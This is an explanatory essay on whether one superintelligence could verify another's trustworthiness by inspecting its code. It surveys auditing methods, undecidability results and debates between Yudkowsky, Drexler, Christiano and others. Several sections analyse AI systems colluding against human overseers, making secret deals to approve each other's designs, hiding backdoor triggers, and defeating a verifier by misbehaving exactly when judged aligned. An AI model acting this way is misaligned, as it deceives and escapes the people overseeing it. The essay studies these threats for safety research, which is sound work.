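# Can a superintelligence verify another superintelligence's trustworthiness by inspecting its code?

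## The question and what an inspector would have to show

A superintelligence is an AI system, so far hypothetical, that outperforms the best human experts at practically every intellectual task. Anyone who had to work or bargain with one, including another superintelligence, would want to know whether it was trustworthy. People judge one another by what they say and do, but an AI system is a computer program, so anyone who has a copy can also examine its code. The question is whether an inspector (a person, a software tool or another AI system that examines a system in order to judge it) could determine whether a system is trustworthy by reading its code, without waiting to see how it behaves.

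Trustworthiness here means that a system will keep to a stated standard of conduct in untested situations, including ones where it would benefit from breaking the standard. This is more demanding than the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) paraphrases. Under that definition, to call someone trustworthy is to judge the probability that they will act beneficially, or at least not harmfully, high enough to consider cooperating with them. The required probability depends on the stakes. A small chance of betrayal may be tolerable in a program that sorts email but not in one that runs a power grid, so an inspection that is good enough for the email program may be of little use for the grid.

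### Source code, weights and two ways of looking

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write in a programming language, usually with names and comments that help people read it. Today's leading AI systems have source code too, but it reveals little about how they behave. At their core is a neural network, whose source code mostly specifies how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. What the network does depends on the numbers themselves, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts over a huge number of examples. Programmers don't choose the individual weights, and none is labeled to show what it does. For such systems, the weights play the role that source code plays in ordinary software, so "inspecting the code" mostly means inspecting the weights.

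A black-box tester chooses inputs and looks at the outputs, without access to the model's internals. White-box inspection examines those internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as covering the weights, the activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output), the gradients (how much the output would change if another number changed slightly) and the freedom to train the model further. With gradients, an inspector can calculate which changes to an input push a model towards bad behaviour, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. Further training can bring out dormant capabilities. Definitions of white-box access differ. Casper and colleagues classify source code and training records separately as "outside-the-box" access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes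 the source code and the training procedure in white-box access.

The main argument against relying on black-box tests is that a system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Testers therefore use rules of thumb about which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that such tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum every auditor needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, and its results are faithful to how that system would behave in practice. "Faithful" is too strong for a system that can tell a test from real use, but testing still examines the running system rather than a file of its code.

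### Five claims in one

An inspector who reports "I have read the code, and the system is trustworthy" has made at least five claims, and the report fails if any of them does:

1. The code shown is the code that runs.
2. It is all of the code.
3. The inspector understands it.
4. What the inspector understands implies good conduct on inputs nobody has tried.
5. All of this stays true after the system learns or changes itself.

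An owner can easily give the inspector the weights of a trustworthy model and run a different one, and examining those weights more closely won't reveal the swap. Attestation addresses this by providing evidence, usually from hardware, that a particular program is the one running on a particular machine.

Even good attestation of one program leaves open whether others are running alongside it. Ruling those out is a larger task than showing that the attested program is present, because the inspector would need to know about all the computing power the other party has. A verdict on the weights also covers only one component of what users call "the AI", which often includes filters on inputs and outputs, stored instructions, a memory and access to other software. Ordinary bugs in the surrounding software can also make an inspection misleading. Brundage and colleagues describe an analysis of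 YOLO, a widely used open-source program for recognising objects in images, which found unchecked operations that could load incorrect but plausible-looking weights into the network. The running system would then differ from the one inspected, even though nobody had acted in bad faith.

Hardly anyone can tell what a column of weights does by looking at it. The inspector therefore needs an interpreter, which may be a person, a software tool or another AI system, to turn code or weights into claims the inspector can follow. An interpreter is trusted if the inspector has independent reason to believe its reports. If that reason rests on another interpreter, the inspector needs a reason to trust that one too, which starts a regress.

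Even a correct interpretation may not be enough to predict what a system will do. Brundage and colleagues give an example where it is enough. If inspection shows that a model labels a picture "wolf" because of the snow in the background, the inspector can predict errors on snowy pictures the model has never received. But that inference goes from a known fault to its consequences. An inspector of a superintelligence would have to infer from everything inside the system that it will not commit serious misconduct on any input, and no single discovery is enough to show that.

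Finally, a verdict that is correct at inspection may not stay correct. Further training changes the weights. A system with a memory can change its behavior while its weights stay fixed, because what it has stored becomes part of its input. If a system can rewrite itself, the inspector has to judge both its present code and every change that code would permit.

### A program that anyone can read

It is tempting to think that the trouble lies in the illegibility of weights, and that a system written in clear source code would be safe to judge by reading. A very short program shows otherwise. In 1742 the Prussian mathematician Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler with a conjecture which, in its modern form, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, primes being numbers such as 3 or 7 that only 1 and themselves divide. So 10 is 3 + 7, and 28 is 5 + 23. Now consider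 this:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
misbehave()
```

The program goes through the even numbers in order, starting at 4. For each, it tries every pair of smaller primes, a check that always finishes. If it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it leaves the loop and runs `misbehave()`, which might send its owner's passwords to a stranger. A student in a first programming course could explain every line. Yet the program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has been able to prove or disprove.

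Testing the program does not help. Computers have checked the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so a machine that ran through a billion even numbers a second would need more than 60 years to get past that point. Until then, the program would look exactly like a harmless one. *Computing the Noncomputable* describes a version that prints the counterexample and stops, and concludes that nobody can rely on running such a program for an answer, because it may never halt.

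Making the program smaller doesn't help either. Theorists measure simple programs as Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a small table of rules, and count the "states" in the table. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) gave a Goldbach machine with 4,888 states and mentioned that hobbyists had since got down to 47 and then 31, though nobody had tested those machines in detail. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), the count is now 25, and researchers have used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to verify that the machine halts exactly when the conjecture is false. They understand this code about as well as anyone could ask, but they still don't know whether it ever halts.

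The missing knowledge is mathematical. In September 2026, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, and that the proof had passed a check in Lean. In the weaker version, the two numbers need not be prime; each only has to have an odd number of prime factors, so 8 (2 × 2 × 2) qualifies. The original conjecture remained open. Suppose a version of the program above searches for exceptions to the weaker statement instead. Before the proof, nobody knew whether that program was safe. If the proof is right, it is certainly safe, though its code has not changed.

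The example does not show that the question is unanswerable, since somebody may settle Goldbach's conjecture tomorrow. Rice's theorem, the stronger result, rules out only a general method that works for all programs, so an inspector could still succeed with many particular ones. A sensible inspector can also refuse this particular program, because no well-meaning author needs a `misbehave()` line and one who wants approval can delete it. Refusal works well for software that people write by hand and want others to read. It works less well for a trained network, in which a disposition to misbehave would be spread over many unlabelled numbers and the condition that triggers it might be just as hard to see.

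### Passing, failing and the standard itself

Computer scientists call a verifier sound if it never passes a system that lacks the required property, and complete if it never fails a system that has it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound. An inspector who rejects the Goldbach program because he cannot judge it stays sound, but if the conjecture is true, he has rejected a harmless program and is not complete. Wrongly passing a superintelligence is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, so most people would accept many wrongful rejections to avoid one wrongful pass. How many they can accept depends on whether any useful system still passes.

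Both words assume there is a specification, a precise statement of the property in question. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of it. Software can check each step, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. When that article appeared, nobody outside the team had reported doing so, though Techno-Science reports that the Lean community confirmed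 the match the day after the announcement.

This suggests that an inspector can sometimes do without understanding the whole of an object, provided the specification is short and clear and a reliable checker does the rest. The Riemann hypothesis meets that condition, but nobody has produced an agreed formal version of "This system will not betray the people who rely on it." In 2020, Brundage and colleagues described formal verification of machine-learning systems as still in its infancy, partly because most of the properties people care about had no specification. One property that did have one was pointwise robustness, which holds when small disturbances to one given input leave the answer unchanged, but this falls far short of trustworthiness.

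The same paper distinguishes formal verification, which seeks proof that a technical claim is certainly true given certain assumptions, from the looser practice of gathering evidence that makes a claim more or less likely. Regulators of nuclear plants largely use the looser approach. They ask for an assurance case, a documented argument that breaks a top-level claim such as "this plant is safe" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. An inspector of AI systems will probably have proof for some of the five claims and only test results for others, so the overall conclusion will be supported by evidence but not proved. Doubts also add up, so someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims, on independent grounds, should be only about 77 per cent sure that all of them hold.

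### Who inspects whom

How hard each claim is to establish depends on the two parties. When the inspector is weaker than the system, as when people inspect a superintelligence or an older AI model checks a newer one, the obvious obstacle is understanding. The system may use concepts the inspector lacks, and if it helped design itself, it may have arranged its internals to mislead. But the Lean proofs show that checking a proof can be far easier than producing one. The stronger system could do the hard part by supplying a certificate, meaning a proof or other evidence that a simple procedure can check. The weaker party would still have to write or approve the specification.

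Two equally capable superintelligences can follow each other's reasoning better than a less capable inspector could, but neither has much more computing power than the other. Simulating an equal in one situation takes roughly as much computation as the equal itself would use there, and the number of situations is enormous. Because both are inspecting at once, what each will do may also depend on what it finds in the other, so neither can treat the other as a fixed object.

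A stronger inspector examining a weaker system is the easy case for most of the five claims. The inspector can run the system many times, and the system is unlikely to have hidden anything that the inspector could not find. But no mathematician has yet determined whether a particular 25-state machine, which has no intelligence at all, ever halts. An inspector's advantage over the program therefore matters less than how well it understands the problem that determines the program's behaviour.

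The last pairing is a system that inspects its own successor. If it built the successor, it knows which files exist and what went into them. Unlike an inspector of a stranger's system, it can also choose a design that is easy to examine. But a successor is usually meant to be more capable than its builder, which makes the builder the weaker inspector. The successor will also build successors, and if each generation has a 1 per cent chance of letting a fault through, the chance that a hundred generations pass without one is about 37 per cent. People who rely on the builder's word for any of this first need a reason to trust the builder.

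## Arguments over whether superintelligences could read one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that superintelligences could read each other's code, although people could not. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 he published MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that such AI will kill everyone. He gives two separate reasons why people cannot read these systems. In item 25, he calls the weights "giant inscrutable matrices". Researchers could graph which words a model was attending to, but they could not tell from the graphs whether it was planning to kill them. In item 33, Yudkowsky expects that even if people could see past the weights, they would find concepts so alien that little would translate into human thought.

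In item 34 he argues that people therefore cannot take part in deals between superintelligences. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, he thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. For example, each might promise not to attack any party that has verifiably made the same promise and can read its code well enough to confirm that it will keep its word. People would not qualify because they could not read the code well enough.

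In item 35, Yudkowsky applies this to a popular safety plan in which one AI checks another's work. He imagines an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer cannot tell what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve. In a second version, the designer's blueprint contains hidden code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two. The checker then only has to read a program written for it to read, which may be far easier than reading the designer.

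Yudkowsky doesn't assume that the systems read each other perfectly. He writes of "(probability distributions over) each others' code", so an informed estimate might be enough. The confidence required depends on the stakes. Let G be what a party gains if the other keeps a deal, L what it loses if the other breaks it, and p the probability that the other keeps it. The deal is worth making when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means p must be greater than L/(G + L). If the gain is 10, p must exceed 90 per cent when the loss is 90, and 99 per cent when the loss is 990.

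One objection is that a superintelligence would need certainty, because it may lose everything if it misjudges another. But its potential loss includes only what it would have kept without the deal. A system that expects people to shut it down next week has little to lose, and might accept quite weak evidence that the other is trustworthy.

### Drexler's objection

Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote early books on nanotechnology, has long argued that people could use several untrusted AI systems to check one another. Yudkowsky gave him the standard objection that twenty entities much smarter than humans, who can all do better by cooperating, will probably find a way to cooperate. Drexler replied that this was no argument against his proposal, and that dismissing a promising approach takes something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set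 of twenty superintelligences would betray one another, but doubted that anyone could obtain such a set with current training methods.

Yudkowsky also argued that each member of the coalition must be able to model the range of ways the others might be thinking, well enough to predict whether they will cooperate. Members don't need similar goals. People cannot model a superintelligence that well, so they cannot join. If they could, he added, they would not need an elaborate arrangement of rival AIs, because they could negotiate with a single one or build one they knew would cooperate.

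Drexler's standard is fair for anyone who claims his approach cannot work. It is too demanding for someone deciding whether to rely on it, because anyone who puts a group of untrusted superintelligences to work should also have to argue that they won't collude.

The two sides also disagree about whether the AIs would gain anything by cooperating. Suppose each of two AIs assigns a value of 1 to controlling the universe and 0 to every other outcome. If they fight and destroy each other, both get 0. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5. So they have a reason to make a deal, even though they want incompatible things. The other side replies that any such alliance would last only until one member was strong enough to break it. If that is right, inspection becomes harder, because each AI has to verify what its ally will do after the ally has grown stronger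 and perhaps rewritten itself.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adapts a chapter of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He says Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. Drexler argues that AI systems can collude more easily when there are few of them, they resemble one another, they communicate freely, they interact repeatedly and see what the others do, they all know these conditions hold, and the collusion can survive a few defectors. Developers can arrange the opposite conditions, and Drexler thinks they often have practical reasons to do so. They might have several different systems propose answers and others look for faults, restrict which systems can send messages to which others, and give each system only the information its task requires.

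Some of these measures would prevent code reading, because a system that never receives another's weights cannot examine them. They do less to stop a system from estimating what the other is probably like, which is all that Yudkowsky's weaker requirement demands. A model that has read widely about how companies train AI could form such an estimate without seeing any weights. Drexler proposes leaving knowledge of the wider situation out of training, which seems practical for a narrow tool but much less so for a model that learns from a large part of the internet.

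The number of systems also matters, but adding more helps less when their choices are closely linked. Suppose twenty critics review an answer, and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a plot. If their choices are independent, the plot goes undetected with a probability of about 12 per cent. If all twenty reason alike and make the same choice, that probability is 90 per cent. Drexler's case therefore depends heavily on keeping the systems different enough that their choices are not closely linked, which cannot be established by counting them.

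Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, objects that realistic proposals for checks and balances don't depend on what the AIs want. Developers can use training to select systems that compete well, for example by searching until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. In his view, Yudkowsky needs to show both that the systems would want to cooperate and that training on behavior people can check would fail to prevent that cooperation. Christiano's answer is strongest where training resembles the situation in which the systems would benefit from colluding, but a system that colludes only when the stakes are real may never face that situation in training.

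Some people who expect superintelligences to ally against humans don't think the alliance requires them to read each other's code. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* calls mutual inspection "plausible enough" but argues that AIs would join forces even without it. So even a proof that superintelligences cannot read each other's code would not make it safe to play them off against each other.

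### Merging

Allies who don't trust each other might also merge into a single agent. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggests that AIs could coordinate far more cheaply than people do by combining their utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent prefers it. If two AIs agree on a common scale, and agree that one deserves 60 per cent of the influence and the other 40, they could build an agent that maximizes 0.6 times the first function plus 0.4 times the second. Neither would then have to trust the other, because one agent would act for both. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an ideal version in which the AIs all read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it can expect, and adopt a shared function that reflects the agreement.

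Dai argues that AIs that can merge have no need for laws among themselves, so preserving today's laws for them would probably be futile. He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, much like retirees in a foreign country, if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. Dai also concludes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that does not, so this safety feature might put it at a disadvantage against its competitors.

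Merging doesn't remove the need for inspection, though, because each party has to know the other's real utility function before combining it with its own. Otherwise, a party can misstate its preferences to get a more favorable compromise. A trained network has no labeled file that lists all the goals it acts on, so an inspector can't check them by reading one, and the network may not have a consistent utility function to find.

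The parties also have to hand over their resources to the merged agent. They could program it to carry out the compromise only if both do so. If only one does, the merged agent would act exactly as that AI would. Neither party then gains by refusing outright, but either could still hand over nine-tenths of what it has and hide the rest, unless the other has some way of finding out.

### The symmetry objection

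Yudkowsky's argument requires superintelligences to be opaque to people but fairly transparent to one another. An obvious objection is that whatever makes an AI opaque to people may also make it opaque to its equals. A superintelligence facing a rival with unfamiliar goals is in much the same position as people facing a superintelligence. Tools that could reveal the rival's motives with certainty would do much to solve the problem of building an AI that people can trust. Without such tools, according to this objection, the superintelligence can find out what its rival will do only by running a complete copy of it.

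The strength of this argument depends on which of Yudkowsky's two reasons for opacity matters more. The quantity of numbers is a bigger problem for people than for machines. A person reading one weight a second would need more than 30,000 years to read a trillion of them, while a computer can do it quickly. But reading something quickly doesn't guarantee understanding it, as the short program built on Goldbach's conjecture shows.

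If AIs think in concepts alien to people, that could support either side of the argument. Two AIs that learned from similar data by similar methods may share those concepts, whereas two with different origins might find each other as strange as people find either of them. Yudkowsky himself remarked to Drexler that the space of possible minds is very wide, which makes it harder to assume that any two superintelligences will understand each other. Christiano doubts that the systems will be as alien as Yudkowsky expects, since they may learn much of how to think by predicting people. That would make them easier for one another to read, but also for people.

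Christiano also doubts that reasoning about code will matter much when AIs first begin to cooperate. He expects those systems to be messy, so they will have to study themselves and each other as people do, by looking at behavior and using the same kinds of tools. He accuses Yudkowsky of asserting, without evidence, that considerations that matter in the long run also matter in the short run. Joey Marcellino similarly writes in a short online post that the "source code" of a superintelligence will probably be a neural network, and that proving things about one may take more computation than anybody has. Someone replied that this might no longer hold deep into an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that formal verification of neural networks, together with cryptography and formal results on cooperation, may let future AIs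 cooperate very widely. Christiano and Marcellino have the stronger argument for systems like today's, which nobody designed to make proofs about them feasible, but neither rules out that later systems will be different.

### What a full simulation would cover

If simulation is the only check left, it may require too much computing power. An AI that uses 1 per cent of its power to simulate an equally capable rival will see less than four days of the rival's activity in a year. That may be enough to check one decision. If the rival would think for an hour about whether to keep a promise, the simulation would take about a hundred hours. But the rival may use part of that hour to simulate the AI that is simulating it, and then neither calculation finishes unless somebody stops it. Agents can sometimes avoid this problem by proving things about each other instead of running each other.

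The larger difficulty is that a simulation covers very few of the possible inputs. Suppose the rival receives a message of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible messages has about 4,700 digits. An inspector with a billion times as much computing power could test a billion times as many messages, but this would take only nine digits off the ratio of possible messages to tested ones. So a big lead in computing power, which supporters of the symmetry objection often treat as what an inspector lacks, would barely improve coverage.

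The inspector could instead simulate a random sample of situations. If it simulates a million and sees no betrayal, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of betrayal in situations of that kind is below about three in a million. But it learns little about a rival that waits for one particular signal, or for the day when it has become the stronger party. Unlike in ordinary black-box testing, the inspector can rewind the simulation, repeat it with small changes and look inside at any moment. An exact copy also cannot tell that it is a copy if its inputs are convincing. But running a copy is still a form of testing, with the same limits on what it can reveal about untested situations. If equals could do nothing else, they could not verify each other's trustworthiness with any realistic amount of computation.

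But some programs can be checked without simulating them. For example, anyone can see that a program that multiplies a whole number by zero and prints the result will always print 0, without trying a single number. Programmers prove less trivial facts about much larger programs in a similar way. The symmetry objection does not show that a superintelligence must lack such shortcuts. They are hard to find in trained networks because the networks are not trained to have them, so superintelligences that wanted others to trust them might design systems that do.

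### Building something easier to read

A system that gains from trade could rebuild itself so that others can check it. An airport checkpoint works on the same principle. Its designers only have to make hiding a weapon more trouble than leaving it at home, even if some smugglers are cleverer than they are. A superintelligence inspecting a rival has a harder task, though. Airport staff know roughly what they are looking for and will get another chance if they miss something, while the superintelligence doesn't know what to look for or whether it will get another chance.

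Rebuilding is also difficult. To carry its goals over into the new design, a system would have to understand its own weights well enough to identify those goals, and having access to the weights is not enough for that. People have not yet worked out how to build their own goals into an AI, and the system would face the same problem with its goals. Showing the new code to a rival is also risky, because the rival can search it for inputs that make it fail.

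Using a representative avoids some of these problems. Each party keeps its own code private and writes a short program to negotiate on its behalf. The two programs run together in a closed environment that reveals only the outcome. The programs have to be simple enough for others to reason about, but the parties themselves don't. People could take part this way, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that they must stay outside any such scheme.

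However, a superintelligence can send an honest representative and then ignore the agreement, so the representatives would have to control whatever is at stake. If each party puts half its computers under the joint control of the two representative programs, neither can get that half back by breaking the agreement. But each party has verified only a short program and a transfer of property. It still doesn't know whether the other superintelligence is trustworthy, and that superintelligence still has the other half of its computers.

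A more far-reaching proposal is for two superintelligences to design a successor together, agree on its goals, watch its construction on neutral ground and hand their resources over to it. Yudkowsky's second story about the staples maximizer already contains a successor, though there the designer builds it alone. A skeptic will say that trusting the successor is the original problem again, since each party still has to verify a superintelligence. Each must also make sure that the other does not keep its old self running or build a second successor in secret.

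The skeptic is only partly right about a machine that both parties build together. Swapping its code is harder when both have watched the construction from the first component, although they would still need evidence that the finished machine runs the agreed program. They also have a written specification that both agreed on, and they can choose an architecture that both understand. An inspector examining an existing rival has none of these advantages.

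The skeptic is right that two superintelligences could build a successor together and still not understand it. A successor that manages the resources of both probably has to be about as capable as they are. If training is the only way to make it that capable, the parties will end up with weights that neither of them chose. Watching the training would not be enough, since AI developers record their own training runs in detail and still cannot tell from those records what the finished model will do. Joint construction looks much more promising if the parties can instead write a superintelligence as clear, provable software, but nobody has shown how to do that.

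The old systems remain a problem in either case. Supporters answer that the successor would outcompete them, so neither party would gain by holding out. That may be true once the successor controls most of the resources, but it offers little protection during the handover. The parties also have to agree on the design, and each has a motive to hide a flaw in it. Watching the construction closely would not expose a flaw already in the agreed plans.

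## Theorems on what no inspector can decide

Two superintelligences might build a system that both can check, but no method of checking works on every system. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is undecidable if no algorithm always finishes and correctly answers whether a given program has it.

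Rice's theorem applies to non-trivial semantic properties, such as "never sends its owner's passwords to a stranger", but not to properties of the text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines", which anyone can decide by counting.

### From halting to harm

The proof relies on an older result. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Suppose somebody had such an algorithm, called `halts`. Then they could write this program:

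```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    else: stop
```

`contrary` can be run on its own code, because code is text and a program can take any text as input. If `halts` answers that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` loops forever, and if `halts` answers that `contrary` will loop forever, it stops. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. Suppose there were an algorithm, `harms`, that always answered this correctly. Take any program T and any input I, and write:

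```
test(T, I):
    run T on I, sealed off from the world
    harm_humans()
```

T cannot affect anything outside while it runs, and the next line, which harms people, runs if and only if T stops. So `test` is harmful exactly when T halts on I. Anyone who had `harms` could apply it to `test` and learn whether T halts, for any T and I. Turing proved that nobody can do this in general, so `harms` cannot exist either. This is true even though `harms` would only read `test` and never run it.

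The proof of Rice's theorem has the same structure. For any non-trivial semantic property, a program that never gives any output either has the property or lacks it, and some other program differs from it in this respect. We can then write a third program that first runs T on I and afterwards behaves like that other program. If T halts, the third program behaves like the other program, and if not, it behaves like the silent one. Only one of those two has the property, so deciding whether the third program has it would also decide whether T halts. The Goldbach program is a special case in which T searches for a counterexample.

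### Why a cleverer inspector has the same problem

Rice's theorem applies to any inspector that is an algorithm, however it works. That includes a superintelligence running on a computer, any committee of such superintelligences, and anything they might build. A superintelligent inspector would settle the question for many programs where people cannot, but not for all programs.

A programmer can even write a program that defeats a particular inspector. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model that contains a copy of its inspector. The model runs the inspector on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned".

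This trick works only if the model can finish running the verifier. A small program with a strict time limit could not finish if the verifier needed a million times more computation than the limit allows. A superintelligence that knew how an equally capable rival would inspect it might be able to. So this obstacle to verification matters little when a strong inspector examines a weak system, and more when the two are equals.

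### What the containment theorem covers

Alfonseca and colleagues then consider containing a superintelligence with a control program that examines everything it is about to do and allows it if and only if it will not harm people. Such a program would have to solve the harming problem. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program, that its input is the state of the world, and that at least one harmful operation is available to it. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

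The title of their paper claims more than this. A machine that can simulate every program is still predictable in some respects. Suppose a program simulates any other program and prints the result, but contains no instruction for using a network. It can carry out every possible computation, but a reader can be sure that it will never send anything over the network by itself. The theorem applies when a harmful act depends on the result of a simulated computation, and a designer can sometimes avoid that dependence.

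Their definition also requires the control program to allow everything that is harmless, so the theorem does not cover a stricter controller that blocks whatever it cannot show to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues say that people will at best have to accept a small but positive error rate, though this holds only for a controller that must give a verdict every time. Their better argument against relying on strict controllers is a judgment about usefulness, which no theorem establishes. Formal verification has worked for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they doubt that anything so restricted could help with epidemics or climate change.

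### Machines that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and propose building AIs that always stop. An ordinary layered neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input. Suppose its input is L bits long and people have written a judge, a function that returns "true" if an output is acceptable for a given input. A verifier can try all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. The network's alignment, in the sense of satisfying the judge, is therefore decidable.

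Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking a system by trying every possible input is impractical, because even a short message has far too many possible versions. They also point out that a system that always stops may still be misaligned. Finding out whether it is misaligned is possible only in principle.

They suggest an easier method: run the judge on each output as the system produces it, and substitute a harmless default whenever the judge rejects it. The combined system's outputs are then certain to pass the judge, and nobody has to inspect the network. But the judge has to be able to recognize a bad output, and nobody can write a judge that does this for a superintelligence's new drug design if nobody can tell whether the design is safe.

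Stopping also becomes harder to guarantee when developers put a network inside a loop, as they do to make an agent that keeps working on a task. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Another of their suggestions is a utility function with a growing time penalty:

U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the time spent, and α and β are positive constants. If rewards are bounded, the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is much better than the penalty, because the penalty gives a system a reason to stop only if the system maximizes U, and an inspector would first have to establish that it does.

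Their most general proposal is to start with components proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems that are proved aligned. The method works well for halting, because a finite chain of components that each halt will also halt. Trustworthiness is harder to preserve. A program that finds weak points in a power grid and a program that sends commands to other computers might each be harmless alone but harmful together.

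### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita replies in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and it can represent such things as the memory and running time of a finite computer.

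The proof again uses the halting problem. For any machine, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt, so that some finite structure satisfies the sentence if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell which sentences some finite structure satisfies would therefore solve the halting problem. An inspector with enough time can check one fixed finite system exhaustively, but no algorithm can decide for every safety claim whether it holds across all finite systems.

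Gumbau Mezquita adds that even a single finite system may take too long to check. In principle, a computer could find the best move in every chess position by working backwards from the final positions, but there are roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to get through. He derives a trilemma from results of this kind: no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for every specification that a self-improving AI might call for. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For single finite systems, the argument assumes that some problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory cannot be solved in a modest amount of time. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

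The trilemma still allows a verifier that is sound and tractable. Completeness is the least harmful property for an inspector of a superintelligence to give up, provided that some useful systems still pass.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem may not count against Melo and colleagues, who want to verify particular systems and don't need a guarantee that covers every finite machine. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying AI might turn into any of those machines, so a guarantee for its present form is not enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about self-modification.

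He represents self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its next version. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status as the present one. The proof applies Rice's theorem directly to this property, which is semantic and non-trivial under his assumptions. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

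This conclusion is too strong because Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A rule that keeps the old version unless the new one comes with a correct proof of safety never does this. If the program starts out safe, it stays safe however many times it changes. Gumbau Mezquita would rightly say that such a system has given up some generality, but it may still be able to change a great deal. Nobody knows how much capability it would lose by refusing changes it cannot prove safe.

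### An inspector that is allowed to say "don't know"

An inspector that may abstain can avoid false verdicts altogether, but it will still have blind spots, and some of them are odd. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, study three properties that an AI system might have:

- It is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
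- It is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to some problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three. Let A be an AI system that examines programs and reports whether they always stop. The proof constructs a program, G, that takes as inputs a program P and a record of A at work. G checks whether the record is a genuine record of A examining P and reporting that P always stops. If it isn't, G stops immediately. If it is, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from what P returns.

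If A is accurate, G always stops, because checking a record takes a finite time and G runs P only when A has concluded that P always stops. People who trust A can therefore prove in a few lines that G always stops, but A itself has to abstain. If A reported that G always stops, there would be a record of that report, and somebody could give G its own code together with the record. G would then have to return an answer different from the one it returns, which is impossible.

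Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for whether a program ever enters a state that people have labeled harmful, provided A itself always stops and never enters such a state. They also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that does not stop within T steps, and anyone who trusts A can give a short proof of this. But A can't report it without running for almost T steps itself. So the problem is not limited to programs that might run forever.

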